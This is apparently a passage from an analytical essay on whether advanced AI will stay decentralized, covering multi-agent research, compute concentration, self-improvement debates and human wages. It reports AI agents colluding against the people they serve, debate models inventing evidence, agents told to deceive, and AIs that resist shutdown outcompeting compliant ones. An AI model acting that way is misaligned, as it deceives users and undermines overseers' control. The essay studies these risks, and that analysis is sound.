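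If this argument is right, a machine could match civilization only by becoming something like a civilization itself, as OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents perhaps did on a small scale. But "decentralized" has at least four meanings, and most of them also describe an army, which has a central command.

| Sense of "decentralized" | In an army | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing happens in many places | Units decide and act on several continents | Data centers run on several continents |
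| Parts are specialized | Cooks, pilots and engineers | A planner, a coder and a tester |
| Parts hold knowledge that the center lacks | A scout knows what is over the next hill | One agent has read files that no other agent has seen |
| Parts have their own goals and property | Mostly absent: a soldier can't sell a tank or decline an order | Agents keep what they earn and may refuse work |

The claim that civilization serves its members depends on the members having separate goals and property, because otherwise nobody has both a reason and a right to refuse a deal. Most arguments that large AI systems must be decentralized are instead about distance, specialization or local knowledge.

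### Distance and specialization

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so it takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometers away. A processor running at 1 gigahertz completes 100 million cycles in that time. A system spread over several continents therefore can't wait for a central controller to approve every step. Electronic markets already have this problem. A commenter on *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* points out that trading machines can usefully communicate only within a few kilometers, because prices change before a message from farther away arrives.

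*Federated Minds*, an essay on a personal website, adds that the number of communication channels grows with the square of the number of participants. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. The essay concludes that the largest systems will have to split into independent agents, but accepts that these might start with identical knowledge and intentions and later merge. Communication delay forces distant parts to act on their own for a while, but it doesn't give them different goals. A British naval captain in 1800 could go months without hearing from London and still serve the same government.

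In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued for building large systems from separate parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart if he is interrupted. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on. With a 1 percent chance of interruption at each step, Hora needs about 1,200 steps to finish a watch and Tempus about 2.3 million.

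Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. In a building with thick walls, the air in each room quickly reaches an even temperature, while heat passes slowly from room to room. To predict how one room will warm up, an engineer needs only the average temperature of each neighboring room. An AI system built this way could handle most details within its parts and pass summaries between them.

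Hora's units own nothing, however, and Hora decides where they go. In *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge denies that specialization is an advantage of decentralization. He argues that central organization lets parts specialize further. A bacterium must do everything it needs to survive, while a nerve cell can give up most of those abilities because the body feeds and protects it. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) predicts that AI will develop similarly, with narrower parts and a more unified whole.

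### Markets inside a program

A better argument for separate property inside a machine starts from the problem of credit assignment. A program that wins a game after 60 moves has to work out which moves helped. In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland proposed doing this with payments. In his "bucket brigade", simple rules bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it. The rule that completes the task collects the reward.

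Suppose three rules act in turn. Each starts with 100 credits and always bids a tenth of what it has. The first rule pays its bid to the system, each later rule pays the rule before it, and the last rule earns 50 credits for success. After one round, only the last rule is richer, with 140 credits. It bids 14 in the second round, so the middle rule ends that round with 104. The middle rule then bids slightly more in the third round, and the first rule starts to gain. Over many rounds, all three approach 500 credits. The reward spreads back along the chain, although no part of the program contains a description of what the whole chain does.

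Eric Baum, another computer scientist, thought such systems often failed because they didn't enforce property rights or keep the amount of money constant. In his "Hayek machine", one program at a time owns the whole problem. It buys the problem at auction from the previous owner, changes something, keeps any reward and sells to the next bidder. Programs that run out of money disappear. In 2000 Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that an economy of this kind, starting from random code, had learned to solve puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks. Competing methods could handle at most 8.

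Miller and Drexler's 1988 papers extended the idea to whole computer systems under the name "agoric computing", from the Greek word for a marketplace. In one of their designs, programs pay rent to keep the data they need in memory, and the system deletes data when no program will pay for it. The system therefore doesn't need a central program to track which data is still needed. Such a program would be hard to build across machines with different owners.

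A market can even produce the beliefs of a single reasoner. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Simulated traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the price serves as the probability. For example, 10 cents is a sensible price for a share in the statement that some very distant digit of π is a 7, until the traders can calculate the digit. If similar shares regularly sell for 30 cents, a trader can profit by selling them. The algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

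These designs show that a market can organize one machine's thinking well, but not that a machine needs one. Developers train today's neural networks without bids or payments. They use backpropagation to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error, then adjust the connection. This requires access to the inside of every part, so payments might still be useful among agents that cannot inspect each other. Genewein and colleagues suggest that auctions and prices could coordinate vast numbers of such agents.

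The property in these markets is also only bookkeeping. Baum's programs could use their money only for bidding, and Baum could have reset every account at any time.

### Where the firm ends

Whether a large AI system will have an internal market or a central manager resembles an old question about companies. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. As *Cores and Seams* summarizes his answer, transaction costs usually make it cheaper to hire people and give them orders than to use the market, but the costs of management rise as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until handling one more task inside would cost as much as buying it outside.

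Suppose a firm spends $5 on bargaining for each task it buys from outside, while managing tasks itself costs $1 for the first, $2 for the second, and so on. The firm will take on five tasks and buy the rest. The table shows what happens when AI cuts one or both of these costs to a tenth.

| What AI makes ten times cheaper | Tasks the firm handles itself |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Bargaining only | 0 |
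| Management only | 50 |
| Both | 5 |

Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs. Lower transaction costs alone would favor markets, but firms will shrink only if bargaining costs fall faster than management costs, and AI may reduce management costs faster.

Bandwidth is one reason a large AI system might not need to be decentralized inside. Genewein and colleagues argue that human organizations need many layers of management because people communicate slowly, while an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee. Suppose 10,000 workers each write a 500-word report every hour. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 330 hours to read one hour's reports. A model that reads 1,000 words a second would need about 83 minutes, so two copies could keep up.

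Copying also removes much of the cost of managing people. A company doesn't have to recruit or train the thousandth copy of an agent, and if the copies share the company's goals, it doesn't have to motivate them. Millidge applies this to new businesses, which large companies are bad at starting. The founders want a large share of the profits, which defeats the company's purpose, and managers resist products that would take sales from existing ones. Agents that cared only about the company's success wouldn't have these conflicts. The company loses this saving if the copies develop different goals, because it then has to monitor them like any other employees.

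These considerations matter for one of the four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe, in which many AI agents of roughly human ability work together. The other routes are larger models, new methods, and AI that improves AI. Some of these groups of agents might become agents themselves in List and Pettit's sense, such as fully automated corporations with goals that none of their members has. Others might be more like economies that nobody designed as a whole. Genewein and colleagues expect both central direction and markets to work in some situations, and consider it an open question which will arise where.

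They also doubt that copies gain as much from working together as people do. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. In today's AI groups, the specialists are often copies of one general model given different instructions, so most of the benefit comes from working in parallel.

### Variety under one owner

A central system can reproduce specialization more easily than local knowledge and variety. Like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Millidge expects local knowledge to matter less as technology improves. Distance would still prevent a worldwide system from having one up-to-date picture of everything, but its regional parts could pool their information and pursue the same goals.

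Variety is a harder problem, as the Walkman example suggested. If a central system explores only where it judges exploration worthwhile, it may repeatedly miss the same opportunities. Millidge suggests that it would need several internal judges with different standards, so that one judge's mistake doesn't end every promising project. The system would still have an advantage over a market, where many firms may unknowingly repeat the same failed experiment.

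DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, shows that one owner can produce useful variety. Its developers trained a league of agents that played against each other, including some trained to find weaknesses in the others, all inside one training program with one overall objective. But StarCraft has a clear winner, so the developers could tell which strange strategies worked, whereas a company that funds a strange business idea may wait years to find out and may cancel the project before then. Millidge leans toward thinking that a central system could eventually explore as well as a decentralized one, but regards the question as open.

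### Societies of thought

Evans and colleagues find a society even inside a single AI model. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), on which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate thoughts before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four conventional models, including a close relative of each reasoning model. Another AI model then checked the text they produced for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, or an objection like "wait, that can't be right".

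Questions and answers appeared in DeepSeek-R1's text 34.5 percentage points more often than in its conventional relative's, and shifts of perspective appeared 21 points more often. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. These figures account for the reasoning models' longer text. The conventional models showed little of this behavior, whatever their size. The judging model also counted voices and found five in one chemistry solution, including a skeptical one that kept rechecking assumptions.

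To test whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim, Lai and colleagues took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found an internal signal that is active around expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then gave the model arithmetic puzzles, such as using 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. Strengthening the signal raised the share of correct answers from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while reversing it lowered the share to 23.8 percent.

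This is strong evidence that the surprise signal matters, but weaker evidence that conversation in general does. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational signal raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening an unrelated one. Reversing the surprise signal made the text less conversational but lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Surprise may help because it accompanies noticing a mistake, and the strengthened model checked its results about six more times per puzzle. But checking does not seem to be the whole explanation, since it and similar habits account for less than a quarter of the gain in the researchers' statistical model.

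Kim, Lai and colleagues also trained a small model on such puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and it began to question and contradict itself without being rewarded for it. Partway through, the judging model identified two distinct voices that referred to themselves as "we". Models first trained on dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of puzzle training, the dialogue models solved 38 percent of the puzzles and the monologue models 28 percent. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. But a version of the original model that had trained on neither dialogues nor monologues eventually caught up.

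The training experiments used small models and simple tasks, so larger models might benefit less. It is also unclear what the voices are. The judging model was fairly good at telling speakers apart in transcripts of real debates, but it would presumably also find several speakers in a play by one author. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

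In either case, the voices come from the same network, and each has access to everything the others have written, so none has local knowledge. None has property either, and the training rewards the final answer no matter which voice proposed it. The voices therefore have nothing to trade, even if a society of thought is a good description of how these models reason.

### When many agents beat one

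Teams of separate agents are more like a society, because each agent keeps its own record of the task and can know things the others don't. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with similar computing budgets. In some teams a coordinator assigned and checked the work, while in others the agents debated as equals. The table shows average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks.

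| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news while another reads company filings, but the tasks in Minecraft, a video game about building things, are not. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished in three steps. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check supplies that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages. Across all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average, but the results varied enormously. Teams of equals had no consistent advantage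 over teams with a coordinator.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 percent of the time, and to hurt when it succeeds more often. If so, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, though people may then use teams for harder ones.

The rule did poorly in a later test. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the 13 comparisons that passed their basic checks, a team of three agents did worse than one agent 12 times and tied once. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and doing so took 5.5 times as many tokens (the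 pieces of text that a model processes).

This team had a serious design fault, as Yang and Shi acknowledge. Its coordinator made plans without access to the descriptions of the available tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the agent that controlled the database carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A better-designed team might have done better, but the fault is also a typical drawback of dividing work, because a single agent would have had the descriptions of its own tools.

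*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to the performance of a team of agents while using far fewer tokens. This stops working when the library contains too many skills that the agent confuses with each other. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy then helps.

The experiments so far provide little evidence about separate goals, because all the agents in a team were given the same task. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, varied the goals. They had pairs of models look for errors in another model's answers. The two models often made different mistakes, so a judge who always knew which one to believe would have made 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than the better model alone. The potential gain was larger when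 the models were more different, for example when they came from different companies.

How much of this potential the pairs achieved depended on their instructions. Models told to win the debate invented evidence and sounded too confident, and the judge usually did worse than the better model alone. Models told to reach agreement dropped correct objections. Models told to help find the truth did better on average than a single model with the same budget. In this experiment, the pairs benefited from having different knowledge but were hurt by having rival goals. Other researchers have found that rival debaters can help a judge, but the results from Chen and colleagues give the owner of a large AI system a reason to want agents with varied knowledge and one shared goal.

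### The right to leave

If every large AI system turned out to consist of specialized agents in many places, with local knowledge and an internal currency, that would support the view that intelligence is social, but it would not make those systems voluntary. The agents in AlphaStar's league, for example, could not refuse a match. In Evans and colleagues' account, the small society an agent creates to solve a problem disappears once the problem is solved.

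An owner might let one agent turn down another's offer, because refusals make internal prices more informative. But the owner would still own the agents, the goods and the money, whereas a person who turns down an offer in a human market keeps his own property. The owner could change the prices, empty the accounts or delete both agents, and neither agent could take its skills to a competitor.

It matters whether the agents have different owners. When a hospital's agents and an insurer's agents negotiate over a bill, either side can break off the talks and go to court. The hospital and the insurer have that protection because of their legal rights, and they would have it even if each used a single agent.

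## Whether superhuman agents would remain many

A hospital can walk away from an insurer's agent only because there are other insurers and courts that neither side controls. If one owner held most of the world's wealth and weapons, the hospital would have no such alternative. The fifth premise therefore requires that there remain many superhuman agents, and Duettmann, Miller and Peterson describe how this could fail. While each party is a small part of the world, everyone can expect the rest to resist anyone who turns to force. Once a single entity is nearly as large as everyone else combined, both that expectation and the consent that depends on it can collapse.

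There is no exact share of the world's power at which one entity becomes a danger to the rest. An entity with 40 percent is weaker than the other 60 percent together, but if only half of that 60 percent is willing to fight, it faces 30 percent and probably wins. In the late 1940s the United States produced well over a quarter of the world's output and, until 1949, had the only atomic bombs, yet it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. The East India Company was never more than a tiny part of the world economy, but it conquered most of India, largely with Indian soldiers, because the Indian states did not unite against it.

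### How soon a small firm could outgrow the world

Take a firm with 1 percent of the world economy that doubles in size every year while everything else grows by 5 percent.

| Year | Firm's share of the world economy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 8 | 64% |
| 10 | 86% |

The firm passes half shortly after the seventh year. Starting a tenth as large would delay this by only about three and a half years, so the small size of every AI company today is little reassurance. The growth rate matters much more. If the original firm grew at 20 percent a year, it would need 34 years to pass half.

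Two things could stop it, and the first is a lack of customers. A firm that depends on selling to others cannot keep doubling while those customers grow by 5 percent, because by the seventh year it would have to sell them about as much as they produce. It could continue only by using most of its output itself, for instance to build robots that build more robots.

Imitation can also limit the firm's share. If everyone else learned its methods after two years and then grew just as fast, its share would stop at 3.5 percent. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a single power is likely if the first power-seeking AI gains power quickly compared with the delay before a second one appears. A lead of six months makes the leader 1.4 times as powerful as its rival if power doubles every year, and 64 times as powerful if it doubles every month. The draft treats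 this comparison as only a first approximation, since other things also affect the outcome. Still, people who agree about the size of today's leads can disagree about the danger because they expect power to grow at different rates.

### The debate over fast self-improvement

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that growth rate on a shared blog in 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide on LessWrong, they debated the subject again on stage in June 2011, and an ebook of the exchanges came out in 2013. They used "foom" for an AI that rapidly improves itself and becomes far more capable than everyone else.

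Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement lets the AI find 0.9 further improvements on average, one discovery leads to about ten in total and the process dies out. If the figure is 1.1, each round brings more improvements than the last, and the 50th brings more than 100 times as many as the first. A modest change in design might raise a program's figure from below one to above one, and its rivals might not have time to copy the change.

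Hanson replied that progress usually consists of many small innovations by many people, and that leaks, sales and imitation spread them. The industrial revolution began in Britain, but neighboring countries were building their own factories within decades. In "Dreams of Autarky," a chapter in the collection by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, he also argued that people imagine future systems as far more self-sufficient than they are likely to be. This matters for the growth example because the firm can outgrow the rest of the world only if it no longer needs customers.

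Later developments support Hanson on one important point. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of which of them predicted better, notes that computing power mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected, and accounts for about half of AI progress even in the estimates most favorable to him. Chips are expensive, and an AI cannot copy them as it copies software. A sudden breakout from a small laboratory is therefore less likely than it seemed in 2008. However, the need for chips also favors whoever can afford the most of them. AI now does a good deal of AI research, so the feedback Yudkowsky described exists, but so far it operates in several companies at once.

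### Growth by merger

A firm can also grow by absorbing others. Wei Dai argued in 2019, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, that advanced AI would remove the main limit on the size of companies, which is that management costs rise as a company grows. Many of these costs arise because people want different things. Managers hide bad news, departments fight over budgets, and owners pay auditors to check on both. If all the workers were copies of one AI that served the chief executive, almost none of these costs would remain.

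Merging also ends a kind of waste that occurs when one monopoly buys from another. Suppose one monopoly makes motors for $20 each and sells them to a second, which builds them into toy boats at no further cost. Customers buy 100 boats if the price is zero and one fewer for each dollar added. The motor maker does best by charging $60, and the boat builder then charges $80. They sell 20 boats and earn $1,200 between them. As one company they would charge customers $60, sell 40 boats and earn $1,600, so both the companies and their customers would gain.

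As far as output is concerned, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not control everything. He thought some countries would notice this, put all their productive resources under a single AI, and outcompete countries that did not.

Dai's argument is strong against the view that markets will keep AI companies small, but weaker as a forecast of a single world power. Shared goals remove conflicts between departments, but they don't provide the variety of judgment that helps a market discover products like the Walkman. And if countries each followed Dai's logic, the result would be one giant AI per country, not one for the whole world. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson also rely on gains from specialization, but these don't settle the question, because a single owner can have specialists too.

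The largest agents might then merge. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Trading incurs transaction costs, while merging avoids some of these but makes it harder to get managers to serve the owners. Two AIs could avoid this problem by creating a third AI to pursue a compromise between their goals and handing everything over to it.

Merging is most attractive when the alternative is war. Two AIs, A and B, want the same 100 factories. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the war destroys 30 factories. On average, fighting would therefore leave A with 42 factories and B with 28. A merged AI that used 57 factories for A's goals and 43 for B's would be better for both. Human states could also gain by bargaining instead of fighting, but they still go to war, partly because neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain after growing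 stronger. A full merger removes this problem because no separate side remains that could break the bargain.

But A would accept anything from 42 factories to 72, so the two sides could still disagree about the split, and each would gain by exaggerating its strength. Each would also need proof that the other was not hiding a reserve. Today's AI models have no explicit list of goals to combine, and they belong to companies that would have to approve the merger. These obstacles may shrink, though probably not all at once, so people might get some warning.

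In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai draws two conclusions from the possibility that AIs could merge. First, AIs that can merge don't need law to keep peace among themselves, which removes Hanson's reason for hoping that they will keep the law that also protects human property. Second, safety measures may put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that allows people to shut it down cannot easily merge with one that does not, so it may lose out to AIs that are free to combine.

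Agents may be numerous without being independent. *AGIs as collectives* points out that anyone who trains one generally intelligent AI will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. Economists measure the effective number of firms in a market by squaring each firm's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If a million agents run on five models, with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, the same calculation gives an effective number of about 3.5 models. This figure is more informative for the fifth premise than the number of agents.

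### Whether separate agents would collude

Even agents with different goals might secretly cooperate against the people they serve. Drexler thinks developers can readily prevent this, at least among systems that answer questions. Collusion is easiest when the parties are few and similar, deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. A developer can reverse all these conditions by using many systems with different training, giving each only the information its task requires, and wiping its memory between tasks. Critics assigned to find faults can then expose a false answer, and a single honest critic may be enough.

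Developers have reason to do most of this anyway, because competing proposals and diverse critics also produce better answers. Drexler adds that a superintelligent system able to guess that others like it exist would also guess that some are unlike it, and would see that a plot was risky.

His argument depends on a designer who decides what each system knows and remembers. In a market, agents have different owners, remember past dealings and can often see each other's prices, and these conditions help colluders. In a simple example, the members of a cartel split a $100 profit equally each round. A member that undercuts the others takes the whole $100 once, but the cartel then collapses and nobody earns anything. With *n* members, staying loyal pays if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 50 percent for two members, 90 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred.

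Large human cartels tend to break up partly because their members can't be sure enough of another round of pricing. AI sellers that reset their prices every minute can be almost certain of one, so even a hundred of them might keep colluding. Fast repricing may therefore remove some of the protection against collusion that Drexler expects from large numbers.

There is some evidence that language models lean toward cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that model-based agents tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity in two standard games. In one, a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is $100 minus the number of units sold, and each unit costs $10 to make. If two rivals each choose the most profitable output given the other's, they produce 30 units apiece, sell them at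 $40 and earn $900 each. If they cooperate, they produce 22.5 units apiece, sell them at $55 and earn about $1,012 each, while their customers pay $15 more per unit. The paper also notes that AI agents are beginning to manage generators and batteries in electricity markets, which economists often model as Cournot games.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Rival AIs might also trust each other more if they could check each other's code before a deal. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied agents that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, as with the two services that shared a network, each side gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

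One agent that Critch and colleagues study defects unless it can find a proof, below a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. When two of these agents, A and B, meet, it seems that A can prove that B cooperates only by proving that B will find a proof about A, which depends on A finding a proof about B, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what would happen, and around 95 percent guessed that both searches would fail and both agents would defect.

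Both agents cooperate if the length limit is high enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both agents cooperate". A proof of it would make it true, because both agents would find the proof and act on it. So a proof exists, and the agents find it.

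By the same logic, an agent that seems nicer does worse against its own copy. If an agent cooperates unless it finds proof that its opponent will defect, two copies of it will both defect, because a proof of mutual defection would also make itself true. The more suspicious agent also can't be exploited by any opponent, and it rewards opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify.

Nobody can yet write such proofs about a large neural network, but language models can write and read short programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The best model predicted with 88 percent accuracy whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, and it did almost as well when scrambled names hid the program's purpose. In a second experiment, AI agents wrote programs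 to play against each other and could revise them after reading the opponent's last version. Agents told to deceive tried feints but did not score much better than their opponents. These results are encouraging, but a model that is wrong 12 percent of the time gives much less assurance than a proof.

Being able to verify code would help both those who want many powers and those who expect one. A hundred AI developers could bind their systems to resist any attacker, and each could check that the others had done so. Ten of them could use the same method to make a reliable pact against the other ninety.

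### Striking first

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson's main objection to building a singleton is that others will attack to prevent it. A government might place a value of 100 on its present position, 0 on life under a rival's singleton, and 40 on the aftermath of a war that stopped the rival. If the government expects the rival to succeed with probability *p*, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), so attacking is better once *p* exceeds 60 percent. The rival can do this calculation too, and may attack first.

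This is a serious argument against a bid by one state or company. It is weaker against a singleton that the great powers build together with agreed shares, because none of them would lose if it succeeded. A race among many powers also carries the danger. In the growth example, the firm has no plan to rule the world, but by the fifth year anyone can see where the trend leads. No state was close to world domination in 1914 either, yet some German leaders favored an early war because they expected the Russian army to be too strong by 1917. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war.

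Duettmann and her co-authors answer that competition for intelligence should be kept separate from the means of violence. If computers and weapons are secure, a country can watch a rival grow rich without fearing for its own safety. This is right, but the defenses have to be ready before the rival pulls ahead. Until they are, an outsider can't easily tell a commercial project from a bid for power, since both use the same chips.

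*Framework for a Hypercapable World* offers another reason for restraint: AI may make the world so rich that fighting over shares is foolish. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Suppose a state can settle for half of a world economy 1,000 times as large as today's, or gamble on getting 90 percent of it and end up with half of today's economy if it fails. On this assumption, the gamble makes sense only if the risk of failure is below 8 percent. If the economy were only going to double, the gamble would make sense at a risk of up to 46 percent.

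Drexler concedes that abundance would not be enough to make states secure, and that they would also need defenses that work and ways to check that nobody is preparing an attack. He also argues that no one can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race. This should discourage a state from trying to dominate, but it will not reassure a government that doesn't know how far ahead its rival is. In "Total Tech Wars", an essay from his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson warns that people who treat a new technology as a total war may bring one about.

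### Who has the computing power

Computing power is the best available measure of concentration. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share alone at about a quarter.

The companies that develop the leading models used less computing power than this suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the operating total at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. But OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled. If two developers with a combined share of 20 percent kept growing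 that much faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips, and investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output.

The gap between the leading developers is also narrowing. Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing more slowly, about threefold a year. So the top developers may be pulling away from everyone else as a group, with no single one taking a growing lead.

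AI companies also depend on their rivals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data center, and part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. This is the kind of mutually beneficial trade between rivals that *Gaming the Future* advocates, though a supplier that gained a lead in AI might keep its chips for itself.

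By the size condition, no AI company is close to being dangerous. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026 was almost $45 billion, or about 0.04 percent of world output. Its actual share was smaller, because revenue includes the cost of what it buys from others. If it doubled every year, it would take 12 years to reach half of the world economy. In 2025, however, its revenue grew tenfold, and at that pace it would get there in three and a half years. Epoch AI considers the even faster growth of early 2026 almost certainly unsustainable.

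Revenue and chips may not reveal who has the most capable AI. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Mutual checks work poorly when the parties cannot see each other's strength. A government that knows its rivals have hidden models, but not how good they are, may overestimate their lead and act out of fear.

Concentration could also increase without any breakthrough. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those that followed the railroad booms could let the dominant firms absorb weaker rivals unless regulators act first. The five companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power are all American. If the US government took control of them, as Dai expects some countries to do with their own industries, that computing power would have a single owner even if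 no company had outgrown the others.

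## What trade with superhuman agents leaves to humans

The owners of advanced AI could stay numerous, keep each other in check and still have little use for anyone else. The fifth premise therefore also requires that people can sell their work to superhuman agents, or own something those agents will pay for. *Gaming the Future* relies mainly on people selling their work. It argues that AIs that are better at everything would still gain by specializing and buying the rest from people, because people would have a comparative advantage in something.

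### Gains from trade and the cost of living

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 units of product A in an hour, or 100 units of product B. A human can make 1 unit of A or 5 of B. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B it makes. The human gives up only a fifth of a unit of A, so she has a comparative advantage in B. If one unit of B trades for 8 units of A, she can work for an hour, sell 5 units of B and receive 40 units of A, when she could have made only 1 herself. The AI also gains, because making those 5 units of B would take it three minutes, and in that time it can make 50 units of A, 10 more than it gives her.

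Trade has raised her income 40-fold, but the AI will never pay more than 50 A for an hour of her work. Suppose that, for every hour she works, the land and energy she needs to stay alive could earn 100 A if AIs used them instead. Their owner will charge her at least that much, so her wage will cover at most half of it. She can't afford to live, even though she and the AI both gain from every trade.

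The theory of comparative advantage does not rule this out, because it only compares trading with not trading. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one or pay above some minimum. It gives the example of horses, which people still keep for pleasure, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

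Further progress could widen the gap. If the AI became ten times better at making both products, it would still give up 10 A to make a unit of B, so an hour of human work would still be worth at most 50 A, while the land might earn 1,000 A. But AI could also reduce the resources people need to live. If better farming and building let the woman in the original example live on a quarter of the resources, her upkeep would fall to 25 A and her wage could cover it.

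The result depends on AI demand for the resources that people live on. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area would supply roughly 15 kilowatts on average, enough for about ten of today's most powerful AI chips. American solar developers already often offer farmers several times the usual cropland rent. Most farmland still grows food because demand for electricity is limited, and a very large AI economy could remove that limit.

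Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledges that two centuries of automation raised average wages, and that most economists therefore expect automation to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys. But past machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, present a simplified model in which machines take over all the remaining tasks within a fixed time. In this model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

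Partial automation can raise wages because people are scarce while many tasks still need them. If machines do half the work of making a car, the people who do the other half can earn more, because each of them now helps to make more cars. If machines do 99 percent of the work, everyone competes for the last 1 percent, and pay falls toward the cost of using a machine. So rising wages in the early years of AI would be poor evidence that wages will stay high.

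### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from wages to the economy, the state and culture. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or decide what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, which may do more than those deliberate choices to keep them in line with human wishes. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

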